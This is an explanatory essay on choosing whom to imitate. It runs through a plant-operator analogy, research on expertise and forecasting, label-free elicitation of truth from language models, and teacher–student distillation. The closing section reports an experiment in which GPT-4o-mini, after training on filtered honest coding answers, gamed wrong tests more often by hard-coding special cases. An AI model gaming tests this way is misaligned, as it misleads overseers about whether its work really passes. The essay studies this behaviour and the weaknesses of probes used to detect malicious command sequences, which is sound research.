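| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |

The actual harm may be much lower. If the harmful decisions scored no better than the rest, their share would stay at about 0.1%. The worst case is most likely when the same behaviour causes both the good score and the harm. For example, operators who bypass a safety lock avoid downtime, so ranking decisions by downtime would put theirs at the top.

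The bound is useful because the engineers do not have to know which decisions are harmful. But they need a rough estimate of how much harm the demonstrations cause before selection, and for rare disasters the rule of three again limits how low that estimate can go. If nobody has seen damage in 10,000 decisions, the harmful share could still be 0.03%, and keeping only the top tenth could raise it to 0.3%.

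The bound also assumes a single round of selection. If the engineers separately keep the top tenth of actions at each of two successive steps, hidden harm from the combined actions could rise by a factor of 100. They can avoid this by ranking complete responses to an alarm and selecting once.

The formula covers the demonstrations that remain, but not everything a student does after training on them. Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, in a published exchange about AI systems designed to avoid risk. Making sure that the student stays within the limit is much harder than keeping the top tenth of a log.

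### Near misses and simulated emergencies

The quickest way to learn more from a short record is to count something more frequent than failures. Suppose each operator has 20 near misses for every wrongly dismissed alarm, where a near miss might be a pressure that enters the danger zone before returning to normal. Experts would then have a near miss on one alarm in 50, and non-experts on one in ten. Over 200 alarms, experts would average four near misses and non-experts 20.

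If the managers kept everyone with ten near misses or fewer, they would almost certainly keep all ten experts and, on average, only 0.3 of the 40 non-experts. Keeping everyone with a clean record over the same 200 alarms left nearly 15 non-experts. Aircraft crossing times helped researchers compare air traffic controllers for the same reason.

Judging operators by their near misses works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. An operator who reacts slowly will have more of both. One who always dismisses a certain pump's alarms may have no near misses, because the pipe weakens without any change in pressure until it bursts. The managers should therefore check whether near misses usually came before past accidents.

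They should also get their data on near misses from the sensors rather than from operators' reports. If operators report their own near misses, the most honest operators will seem the most dangerous, and choosing whom to imitate from these reports would encourage everyone to stop reporting.

Simulators can produce emergencies as often as the managers like. Suppose experts handle 90% of simulated emergencies correctly and non-experts 60%. If each operator faces 20 and needs 16 correct responses to pass, about ten experts and two non-experts will pass, so 82% of that group will be experts. The managers would get the same share from 1,000 real alarms by allowing one failure, but that would take years instead of days.

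However, engineers can simulate only the emergencies they have thought of, and operators in a simulator know that the next alarm matters. Someone who responds well to 20 alarms in an afternoon may still miss the only real alarm in a month of false ones. The managers could mix a few simulated emergencies into many hours of routine work, which would take longer but be closer to the job. They could also check whether simulator scores predict near misses on real shifts. If they don't, a high score is weak evidence of skill, even if the test covers many emergencies.

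### Longer records, cautious estimates and milder selection

Longer records help when luck changes and skill does not. The managers can make luck change by rotating operators between units. Ten years on one protected unit is in effect the same test repeated, so it is weaker evidence of skill than good results on ten different units. Rotation requires operators to learn each unit, but it reduces the effect of lasting luck, such as being assigned to a protected unit, while waiting for a longer record does not.

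Until longer records exist, the managers can avoid overreacting to short ones by pulling each operator's estimated failure rate towards the average of the group. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the ten experts and 40 non-experts have the failure rates given earlier, the average is 4.2 failures per 1,000 alarms. A formula that suits the spread between the two groups is:

estimated failure rate = (6.9 + failures) / (1,641 + alarms)

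In effect, everyone starts with an average record of 1,641 alarms, and their own results gradually outweigh it.

| Record | Raw failures per 1,000 | Estimated failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 200 alarms | 0 | 3.7 |
| One failure in 200 alarms | 5 | 4.3 |
| One failure in 1,000 alarms | 1 | 3.0 |
| No failures in 1,000 alarms | 0 | 2.6 |

An operator with one failure in 1,000 alarms is more likely to be an expert than one with no failures in 200. Given the failure rates assumed here for experts and non-experts, the chances are 73% and 36% respectively. A manager who went by raw rates would wrongly prefer the second operator.

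Shrinkage cannot help much when everyone's record is equally long, because it pulls all the estimates towards the average without changing their order. The operator with the best raw record still comes first, but may be the wrong one to imitate where early luck makes later luck more likely, as on the units that clog. The managers need to compare people on the same kind of unit before shrinking the estimates. They must also estimate the average and the spread from their own data, which is difficult if the whole plant has had only a few failures.

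Milder selection limits the harm from errors that the managers have not thought of. If all operators contribute equally, training on the better half can at most double any hidden harm per decision, while training on the single best of 50 could multiply it by 50. However, milder selection also leaves more non-experts in the pool, so the gain in skill is smaller.

How strictly the managers should select therefore depends on whether the operators as a group are already safe enough. If the operators' average decision is acceptable and the managers mainly want fewer needless shutdowns, they can select mildly and accept a smaller gain. If the average operator is dangerous, mild selection will leave the student dangerous too. The managers would then need to measure the danger directly, through near misses or simulations, before choosing anyone to imitate.

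## Does skill on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Near misses and simulated emergencies help because the managers can find out who handled them well. But they most need good judgement on alarms that nobody yet knows how to handle correctly, such as the first warning of a kind of accident that has never happened at the plant. Scores on questions with known answers, such as Cooke's seed questions, help the managers decide whose judgement to trust on those alarms only if the skill carries over.

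The value of a good score depends on r, the correlation between skill on checkable questions and skill on uncheckable ones. If both skills follow bell curves, and the managers measure both in standard deviations from the average, then:

expected skill on uncheckable questions = r × skill on checkable questions

The best of 50 operators is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above average on checkable alarms. The table shows how much of that advantage remains on uncheckable ones.

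| r | Expected advantage of the best operator, in standard deviations | Chance that the better of two operators on checkable alarms is also better on uncheckable ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 80% |

The managers can't calculate r without the answers to the uncheckable questions, so they have to judge it indirectly, starting with how people acquire skill.

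### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached this question with opposing views. Klein had studied firefighting commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had studied errors, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had felt sure he could tell which candidates would do well as officers, but the results showed that he could not. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they describe how they set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

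They treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. People can learn such patterns only under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough that some signs reliably indicate what is happening or will happen.
- People get long practice, with quick and clear feedback on whether they were right.

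Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task as well as on a person's knowledge and character. Some researchers studied fields such as physics and found impressive experts, while others studied fields such as clinical psychology and found poor ones. Shanteau suggests that they disagreed about experts because they had looked at different kinds of work.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, because infected infants show signs of it fairly reliably and the nurses soon learn which infants were infected. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but going through particular cases with researchers revealed a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the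 signs of infection in adults.

Experts who make long-range political forecasts meet neither condition. Philip Tetlock followed such forecasts for years and found that highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because large historical developments are too complex to predict and the feedback comes late and is hard to interpret. Larrick and Feiler add that political events often have unique causes, so forecasters have no similar cases to learn from.

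Someone deciding whom to imitate therefore has good reason to trust an experienced nurse's judgment about the next infant before the outcome is known, but much less reason to trust an equally experienced and confident political expert's forecast of the world in 30 years.

Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions would have looked excellent. At the plant, an operator who shuts down the line whenever a certain alarm sounds never learns whether it would have been safe to continue. He could do this for 20 years and become more certain each time that he had prevented an accident.

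### Where a person's expertise stops

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of occupations with real experts and one of occupations without them. Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and they believe this is usual. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

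*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that the accuracy of temperature and rain forecasts differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. If the same is true of alarms, the managers should spend less time ranking the operators and more time working out which kinds of alarm anyone at the plant could have learned to judge.

The recognition account also explains why skill tends not to extend beyond familiar situations. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which chess masters recalled positions from real games much better than novices did, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They also report that superior performance in one field transfers little to others. The uncheckable alarms at the plant are in the same field as the checkable ones, so some skill should carry over, but perhaps only where the same signs matter. Kahneman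 and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Years of fighting ordinary fires would not have taught them when such a building will collapse.

People often can't tell when a question is outside their competence. Confidence comes largely from how well the available information fits together, so thin and repetitive evidence can make people very sure of themselves. Kahneman and Klein note, however, that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence. The managers could therefore include a few questions that nobody at the plant has had a chance to learn about, and see which operators say they don't know. If an operator confidently answers them all, the managers have reason to doubt his other uncheckable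 answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters of global disasters face this problem in an extreme form, because nobody can practise predicting human extinction. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the results of a tournament that brought together experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts over short periods.

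*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The experts estimated a much higher risk of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and the two groups still disagreed after months of debate.

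By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in a forecasting tournament on existential risk had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

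The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
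| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of these questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depend on how fast AI improved, so someone who underestimated that would probably get all of them wrong. Together they are therefore stronger evidence than one question but much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

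Experts' greater accuracy on AI may also be weak evidence of insight into AI, because experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology too, where they were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and AI happened to be a field where optimists were right.

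The institute then compared people's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are most credible.

This result is consistent with skill carrying over and with it not carrying over. If the most accurate forecasters were also better at judging long-range risks, their estimates would be closer to the truth. Accuracy would then correlate with the estimates if most other people's estimates were too high, or if most were too low. If the others erred about equally in both directions, the correlation would be near zero, although the best forecasters' estimates would be closer together. We can't yet check which is the case, because nobody will know the true answers for a long time.

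The short-range questions were also a poor measure of skill. Individual forecasters did no better than rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. As with clean safety records, a forecaster can do well on such questions by always predicting no change, but would then miss a rare disaster.

### Whom to believe about unprecedented dangers

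Someone choosing a forecaster to imitate could reasonably use results on the tournament's short-range questions to exclude people who do very badly. But for extinction risk, the results give little reason to prefer the most accurate expert or superforecaster to the others, and no reason to prefer those with the highest or lowest estimates.

On the checkable questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. For very unlikely events, though, the result depends heavily on how the forecasts are combined. If one well-regarded operator puts the chance of a reactor explosion at their plant this year at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer because it treats a tenfold difference equally in either direction, is 1 in 10,000.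 The plant has never had an explosion, so its records can't show which method is better.

Sometimes the managers don't need to decide whom to believe. If an explosion would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year on the first operator's estimate and $5,000 on the second's. A relief valve that prevents the explosion for $3,000 a year is worth buying either way. A valve that costs $100,000 a year is worth buying if the managers use the first estimate or the ordinary average of the two, but not if they use the second estimate or the geometric mean.

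When a decision does depend on the estimate, the managers can ask both operators for predictions they can check sooner. If the first operator expects an explosion because a pipe is corroding, he should be able to predict how thin its wall will be at the next inspection. A correct prediction would support his reasoning about corrosion, though it would not show how likely a thin pipe is to burst. The tournament will allow a similar check in 2030, when more of its questions will have answers. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-range risks.

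### Training a model on easy answers, or on none

The managers could also use a language model as the exemplar. A large model has been trained on engineering manuals and accident reports, so it may already be able to tell a real alarm from a false one. But it is hard to get the model to give the true answer instead of what people usually write. If the engineers train it on the operators' verdicts, it will learn the operators' mistakes.

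One approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, is to train a model on easy cases with known answers and hope that it learns to answer truthfully in general, so that it also does well on hard cases. A manager who picks an operator for his handling of minor alarms is similarly hoping that the operator will handle serious ones well.

Label-free elicitation, which researchers call unsupervised elicitation, uses no known answers at all. Internal coherence maximisation, a method published in 2025, searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best. Roughly, it gives each possible set this score:

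score = the sum of ln P(label given all the other labelled examples) − a penalty for contradictions

The computer hides one label at a time, shows the model the rest, and records the probability the model gives the hidden one. Suppose there are four alarms, and the model can predict each correct label from the other three with 90% probability. The correct set then scores 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. A random set whose labels the model predicts with only 50% probability scores 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77, so the method prefers the correct set. The penalty applies when, for example, two different answers to the same sum are both labelled "true".

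An older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the model's internal activity. Engineers attach "yes" and then "no" to the same claim and record the activity each time. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activity into a probability that the completed statement is true. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

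If the probe gives the two versions probabilities of 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.01. If it gives both 50%, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives both 90%, the loss is 1.45. The loss is therefore lowest when the probe's answers are confident and do not contradict each other.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these methods have done well in tests. With small training sets, models trained on labels from internal coherence maximisation matched models trained on the true labels. On ten varied sets of language tasks, CCS did better than simply asking the model. Probes trained on simple true-or-false statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. If a model already contains the answers, engineers may need very little outside help to extract them.

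But researchers could confirm these successes only on tasks with known answers. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test data are also unrealistically convenient, and they built harder data to test how much that matters.

### Labels that fit together without being true

Labels can be easy to predict from one another because they follow a pattern other than truth. Suppose the night shift wrote some of the four alarm reports in a distinctive style. If the labels record which shift wrote each report, the model might predict each label with 95% probability. That set would score −0.21, higher than the correct set's −0.42. CCS has the same weakness, because its criterion can be met by any property that is clearly present in one version of a statement and absent from the other.

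Canavan and colleagues call such patterns salient non-truth features. In their first experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from a pair. The researchers then added a distraction unrelated to which solution was right. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one answer, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers ran the same tests on the easy-to-hard probe, which had learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger.

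The results were worse with naturally occurring distractions. One dataset contained true and false political statements, with no link between truth and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all but one type of method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. In another dataset, the prompt asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit. All but one method gave labels that matched whether the comments were toxic at least about as closely as whether they were explicit.

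The second challenge was imbalance. Nearly all the plant's alarms are false, and nearly all the computer commands that a company's staff run are harmless. Canavan and colleagues used ten-command sequences, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware, and varied the share of safe sequences in the training data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

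When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. That probe never saw those sequences in training, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Even 0.87 would be hard to rely on for safety. If the suspicion scores for safe and malicious sequences followed bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the malicious sequences would mean also flagging about 38% of the safe ones.

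These figures may also depend on an accidental difference between the safe and malicious sequences. A weaker AI model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A method that detected only the weaker model's style, and not malice, would score 0.79.

Training on an imbalanced set did not always hurt the probes. On the mathematics problems, two kinds of label-free probe did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but much worse when trained only on correct solutions. The first result surprised the researchers, who had expected both extremes to hurt.

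For the third challenge, they mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions scores in the middle. To measure this, the researchers drew equally from the two kinds of question and calculated:

relative confidence = half the variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores together

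A method scores 100% if it gives every opinion the same middling score and its mathematics scores average out to that score too, and 50% if it treats both kinds of question alike. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some were good at distinguishing correct from incorrect mathematics. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that one method ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. Like Kahneman and Klein's overconfident professionals, these methods gave no warning when they moved from questions with answers to questions without them.

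### Combining several methods

Canavan and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. One was ensembling, which combines up to 256 probes in the hope that some track the truth. In one version, they reversed a probe's outputs unless it agreed with the probes already included on more than half the examples. This is close to choosing people by their agreement with each other, and it has the same weakness when most of the probes track the same distraction.

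The other remedy combined label-free methods with easy labelled questions. One version trained a single probe on both. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble by its AUROC on the easy questions, much as Cooke weights experts by their answers to seed questions. A probe that scored 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5. This should help against a distraction like the professor's opinion, because a probe that tracks only his opinion has no advantage on easy questions where no professor appears.

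Both remedies sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three challenges. In the political data, only ensembles built from the main patterns of variation in the model's activity avoided labelling statements by their political leaning. Ensembles of this kind still confused toxic comments with explicit ones.

Canavan and colleagues did not test the strongest forms of label-free elicitation. They left out methods that retrain the whole model, and they replaced internal coherence maximisation with a less compute-intensive substitute that had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. The models they tested were small and had to answer without reasoning step by step. More demanding consistency checks might also rule out more of the wrong patterns. However, the researchers gave the label-free probes help that a real chooser might lack, because they used the true answers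 to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

### Truth and common opinion

For someone who wants expert judgement, the most worrying distraction is what a typical person would say. Language models learn by predicting human writing, so they need to represent common beliefs well, including false ones. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth, although the closest they came to testing this was their experiment with the professor's opinion.

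Suppose most of the plant's operators wrongly believe that low-flow alarms from a certain pump are harmless, and the alarms are labeled that way throughout the logs and training notes. "Harmless" is then easy to predict for each alarm from the labels of the others, and it contradicts nothing else in the records. A label-free method could confidently return this shared mistake, even if the model's training data also included enough about pumps for it to work out the right answer.

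Ordinary tests may not reveal whether a method recovers the truth or only common opinion, because the two usually coincide. If the typical educated person is right on 97 of 100 test questions, a method that recovers common opinion will score 97%, and so will a method that recovers the truth with three errors. That score is equally likely under either explanation, so only questions that most people get wrong can separate them.

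Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method may fail without anyone noticing, since people most want to use it where they have no answers to check it against. The managers can reduce this risk by collecting past alarms that most operators misjudged and engineers later settled, for example by taking the equipment apart. They can then train the method without the engineers' findings and see whether its answers match those of the engineers or the majority. A method that repeats the majority's mistakes is unsafe to use on alarms that nobody can check. If its answers match the engineers' findings, it has avoided some common errors, though it may still repeat others that the plant has yet to discover. The managers can also test operators who have not heard the findings on the same cases.

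## What does the student take from its exemplar?

Even if the managers have found the operator at the plant who handles alarms best, including alarms that most colleagues misjudge, the student might do better by imitating someone else. That operator may rely on information the student won't have, or respond in ways the student cannot learn to reproduce. The student may also pick up habits that never affected the operator's results.

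### Do the best performers give the best advice?

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) ran a series of studies with 8,693 participants to test whether people learn more from top performers. Many participants played Word Scramble, in which players have 60 seconds to find as many words as possible in a grid of 16 letters.

In one study, 100 people played six rounds of a game and wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people then played the game, some with advice from a randomly chosen adviser and some without. People improved after receiving advice, but the best players' advice helped no more than the others'. A similar study with darts gave similar results. Recipients nevertheless thought the best performers' advice had helped them more, although they didn't know how well their advisers had performed.

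According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More*, two assistants rated the advice on seven properties, such as how articulate and authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, but it did not predict how much they improved. Levari and colleagues suggest that skilled people may leave out steps that have become automatic, or may explain things badly. Recipients may also be unable to act on a long list.

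The recipients had only a few minutes to use the advice, and *Top performers don’t always provide the best advice* (Young, 2022) points out that longer lists might help with more practice. The researchers also distinguish advice on how to do something from advice on what to do. For example, an investor who cannot teach investing may still be worth following when he names a share to buy.

A student that imitates an operator's actions is more like someone who buys that share. It doesn't need the operator to explain anything, so these studies don't show that the best operator's log makes poor training data. The studies matter more if the plant trains the student on operators' written explanations, because the managers may prefer the longest ones.

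### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Experiments with AI models test the question more directly. Stronger teachers produced larger gains in the particle physics experiment described earlier, but they do not always do so with language models.

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (*In Good GRACEs*, 2025) had 15 teacher models write solutions to mathematics problems, then trained small student models on each teacher's solutions. Some teachers that solved the problems well, such as the Gemma-2 models, produced relatively weak students. The researchers developed a score called GRACE to find a good teacher without training a student on each teacher's solutions.

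GRACE needs only a small sample of a teacher's solutions, a sixtieth of what the student would train on. For each solution, a computer calculates the student's gradient, which shows how the student's parameters would have to change to make that solution more likely. It then divides the sample into parts and compares the gradients in each part with those in the rest:

GRACE = the average over all solutions of the sum of (gradient in direction j)² / (λⱼ + a small constant)

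Here λⱼ is the share of the other parts' gradients, scaled to equal length, that lies in direction j. Lower scores are better. Large gradients raise the score because they mean the solutions are far from what the student would write. Gradients in unusual directions raise it further, since a gradient of the same size counts about ten times as much in a direction with a λ of 0.05 as in one with a λ of 0.5. A teacher therefore scores well if its solutions require modest changes to the student and few of them require changes unlike the rest.

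GRACE's ranking of teachers correlated with their students' accuracy at up to 0.86. Choosing a teacher by GRACE instead of by the teacher's own accuracy improved the student's performance by up to 7.4% on school-level problems and about 2% on competition problems.

The score needs no answer key, so a chooser without one can use it. It should also expose a teacher that writes nonsense, because random text produces large gradients. But a teacher that repeatedly makes the same mistake in a style close to the student's own could still score well. GRACE is better suited to choosing among teachers already known to be competent than to identifying competent ones.

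Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters with the help of 24 different teachers. The student learned from real text and from the teacher's predictions at the same time:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the real text + α × mismatch with the teacher's predictions

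They tried six values of α and reported the best result for each teacher. The table shows the four teachers that had trained on the most text, 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy is the average over 15 tests, and the last column compares the student with one trained without a teacher.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's accuracy | Improvement in student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
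| 0.7 billion | 40.1% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 43.2% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 46.6% | 2.8% |

The best of these teachers was the same size as the student. The differences are small. The student's accuracy without a teacher was about 40%, so a 1.5% improvement is only about 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also found these test results noisy. But the student's ability to predict text from unfamiliar sources showed a similar reversal, with the gain from the largest teacher falling from 8.9% to 7.2% when that teacher's training increased from 100 billion to 300 billion tokens.

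Weak teachers could help too. A teacher with fewer than half the student's parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens compared with the student's 50 billion, improved the student's accuracy by 1.3%. The best α for that teacher was 0.2, so most of the weight was on real text. The chess models that outperformed their demonstrators, by contrast, learned only from the demonstrators' games.

*Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes choosing different teachers for different stages of training. In pretraining, Mistral Small 3.1 produced a better student than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, students benefited from the stronger teacher.

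Researchers often call this difficulty a capacity gap, because they think a small student cannot reproduce everything in a much larger teacher's predictions. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the stronger teacher helped in post-training, when the student was no larger. Lu and Liu also blame differences between the models' architectures and too much training of the teacher, while GRACE's results suggest that the distance between the teacher's answers and the student's own matters. Engineers had also made Mistral's student by removing parts of the weaker teacher, Mistral Small 3.1, so the two probably represented text in similar ways.

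The managers do not need to settle the cause if they judge exemplars by the students they produce. They could train a small student on each of three promising operators' decisions and compare the students on alarms that engineers have already resolved. This would show whose decisions the model can learn, though only for the kinds of alarm in the test.

### When the exemplar knows something the student does not

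An exemplar can also be hard to copy because they notice things the student can't. Suppose an expert listens to a pump before responding to a certain alarm. Half the time he hears grinding and shuts the pump down, and otherwise he dismisses the alarm. He is right every time, but the student learns only from a log of the screen and his responses, and the screen looks the same in both cases. A student that imitates him will shut the pump down at random half the time, so it will ignore half of the real faults.

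Weihs, Jain and colleagues, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly, but sees less than its teacher, learns an average:

student's chance of an action = average of the teacher's chance of that action over all situations that look the same to the student

Their main example is a game with four doors. Door 1 always hides a reward of 1, but opening it requires a long code that the player has to discover. The other doors open without a code. One of them, chosen at random in each game, hides a reward of 2, and the other two cost the player 2. An expert who knows where the reward is will go straight to it every time. A student that copies the expert without this knowledge will choose among the three unlocked doors at random:

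average reward = (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −0.67

The student would do better to learn the code and collect 1 every time, but the expert never demonstrates this, so more demonstrations would not help. Further training by trial and error might not help either, because the student would have to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then enter the right code by chance. A random guess at a ten-digit code has a one in ten billion chance of being right.

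A less skilled exemplar may be safer to copy. An operator who cannot tell a harmless noise from a real fault, and always shuts the pump down, will cause needless shutdowns, but a student that copies him will not ignore a real fault. In a game where players search a grid for a goal, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better from teachers whose field of view was closer to their own.

Their remedy, called ADVISOR, has the student imitate only where imitation can work. During training, a second model tries to predict the teacher's actions from what the student sees. The difference between its predictions and the teacher's actions determines how much the student should imitate:

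weight on imitation = exp(−k × difference)

The rest of the weight goes to learning from rewards, and developers choose k. In the door game, the teacher picks one door with certainty, while the second model can only give each of the three doors a probability of one third. The difference between them, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is ln 3, or about 1.1. If k is 4, the weight on imitation is 1/81, and the student learns almost entirely from rewards. ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reward learning and fixed combinations of the two on a range of simulated tasks.

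The plant would need a realistic simulator to use this method. A cheaper solution is to install a microphone and add its recordings to the log. To find out what else is missing, the managers could ask operators to work from the screen alone in a simulator. If an expert's accuracy drops sharply, he has been using information that the log does not contain.

### Aiming for any correct answer

An exemplar's actions sometimes vary in ways that don't affect the result. If two valves can be closed in either order, some operators may start with the left and others with the right, and the student gains nothing by learning how often they choose each order. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that tries only to give a correct answer, rather than to match how often the demonstrator gives each correct answer.

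In ordinary imitation, the learner looks for the demonstrator who best explains the data. This works well if the learner can narrow down the possible demonstrators in advance, but many different demonstrators can follow the same rule about what is correct. Suppose there are 100 situations, each with two correct responses. In each situation, a demonstrator may use only the first response, only the second, or both equally often. That gives 3¹⁰⁰ possible demonstrators, a 48-digit number, who all follow the same rule.

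Joshi and colleagues therefore have the learner consider possible rules instead of possible demonstrators. If the demonstrator is always correct and the learner sees m demonstrations, the learner's error rate is at most roughly:

error rate ≈ ln(number of possible rules) / m

The logarithm is about 7 for 1,000 possible rules and about 110 for the 3¹⁰⁰ demonstrators, so ordinary imitation would need about 16 times as many demonstrations for a similar guarantee. Joshi and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation can fail altogether when the learner knows little about the demonstrator, even if the set of possible rules is small.

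This method makes a good exemplar easier to learn from, but it doesn't help the managers find one, because the learner treats whatever its demonstrator does as evidence of what is correct. It doesn't close the imitation gap either, because the right response to the grinding pump depends on a sound that is missing from the data.

### Honest results with suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers tested whether strict rejection sampling removes whatever is undesirable in an exemplar. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on programming answers from which they had removed all cheating.

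Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the wrong test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A model could pass that test only by cheating, such as by writing a program that handled those three numbers as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its answers.

They then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and used another model to look for remaining cheats. They also inspected the data themselves and removed two or three cheats the model had missed, which left 146 examples. Before training GPT-4o-mini on these, they deleted the instruction that had encouraged cheating, so the honest answers appeared to follow an ordinary request.

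After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, the model learned to cheat less. The final answers were the same in both cases, so rewarding dishonest programs did not cause the increase.

The researchers think the written reasoning explains much of the effect. Half of the training examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In some examples, the model considered writing a special case before deciding to solve the problem properly. The original instruction had been deleted, so the student learned from these examples to think about passing tests without being asked.

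The honest programs may instead have carried a hidden trace of the instruction that only a closely related model could pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more often after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training on examples without the instruction than on examples with it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so a hidden trace may have contributed, but it cannot explain the whole effect.

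A more direct test would delete the reasoning and train only on the finished programs. Several commenters proposed this, and the researchers agreed it would be informative. Critics also questioned the claim that training on honest answers produced nearly as much cheating as normal training on cheats alone. The normal training had kept the instruction to pass the tests, so the model might have learned to cheat only when told to.

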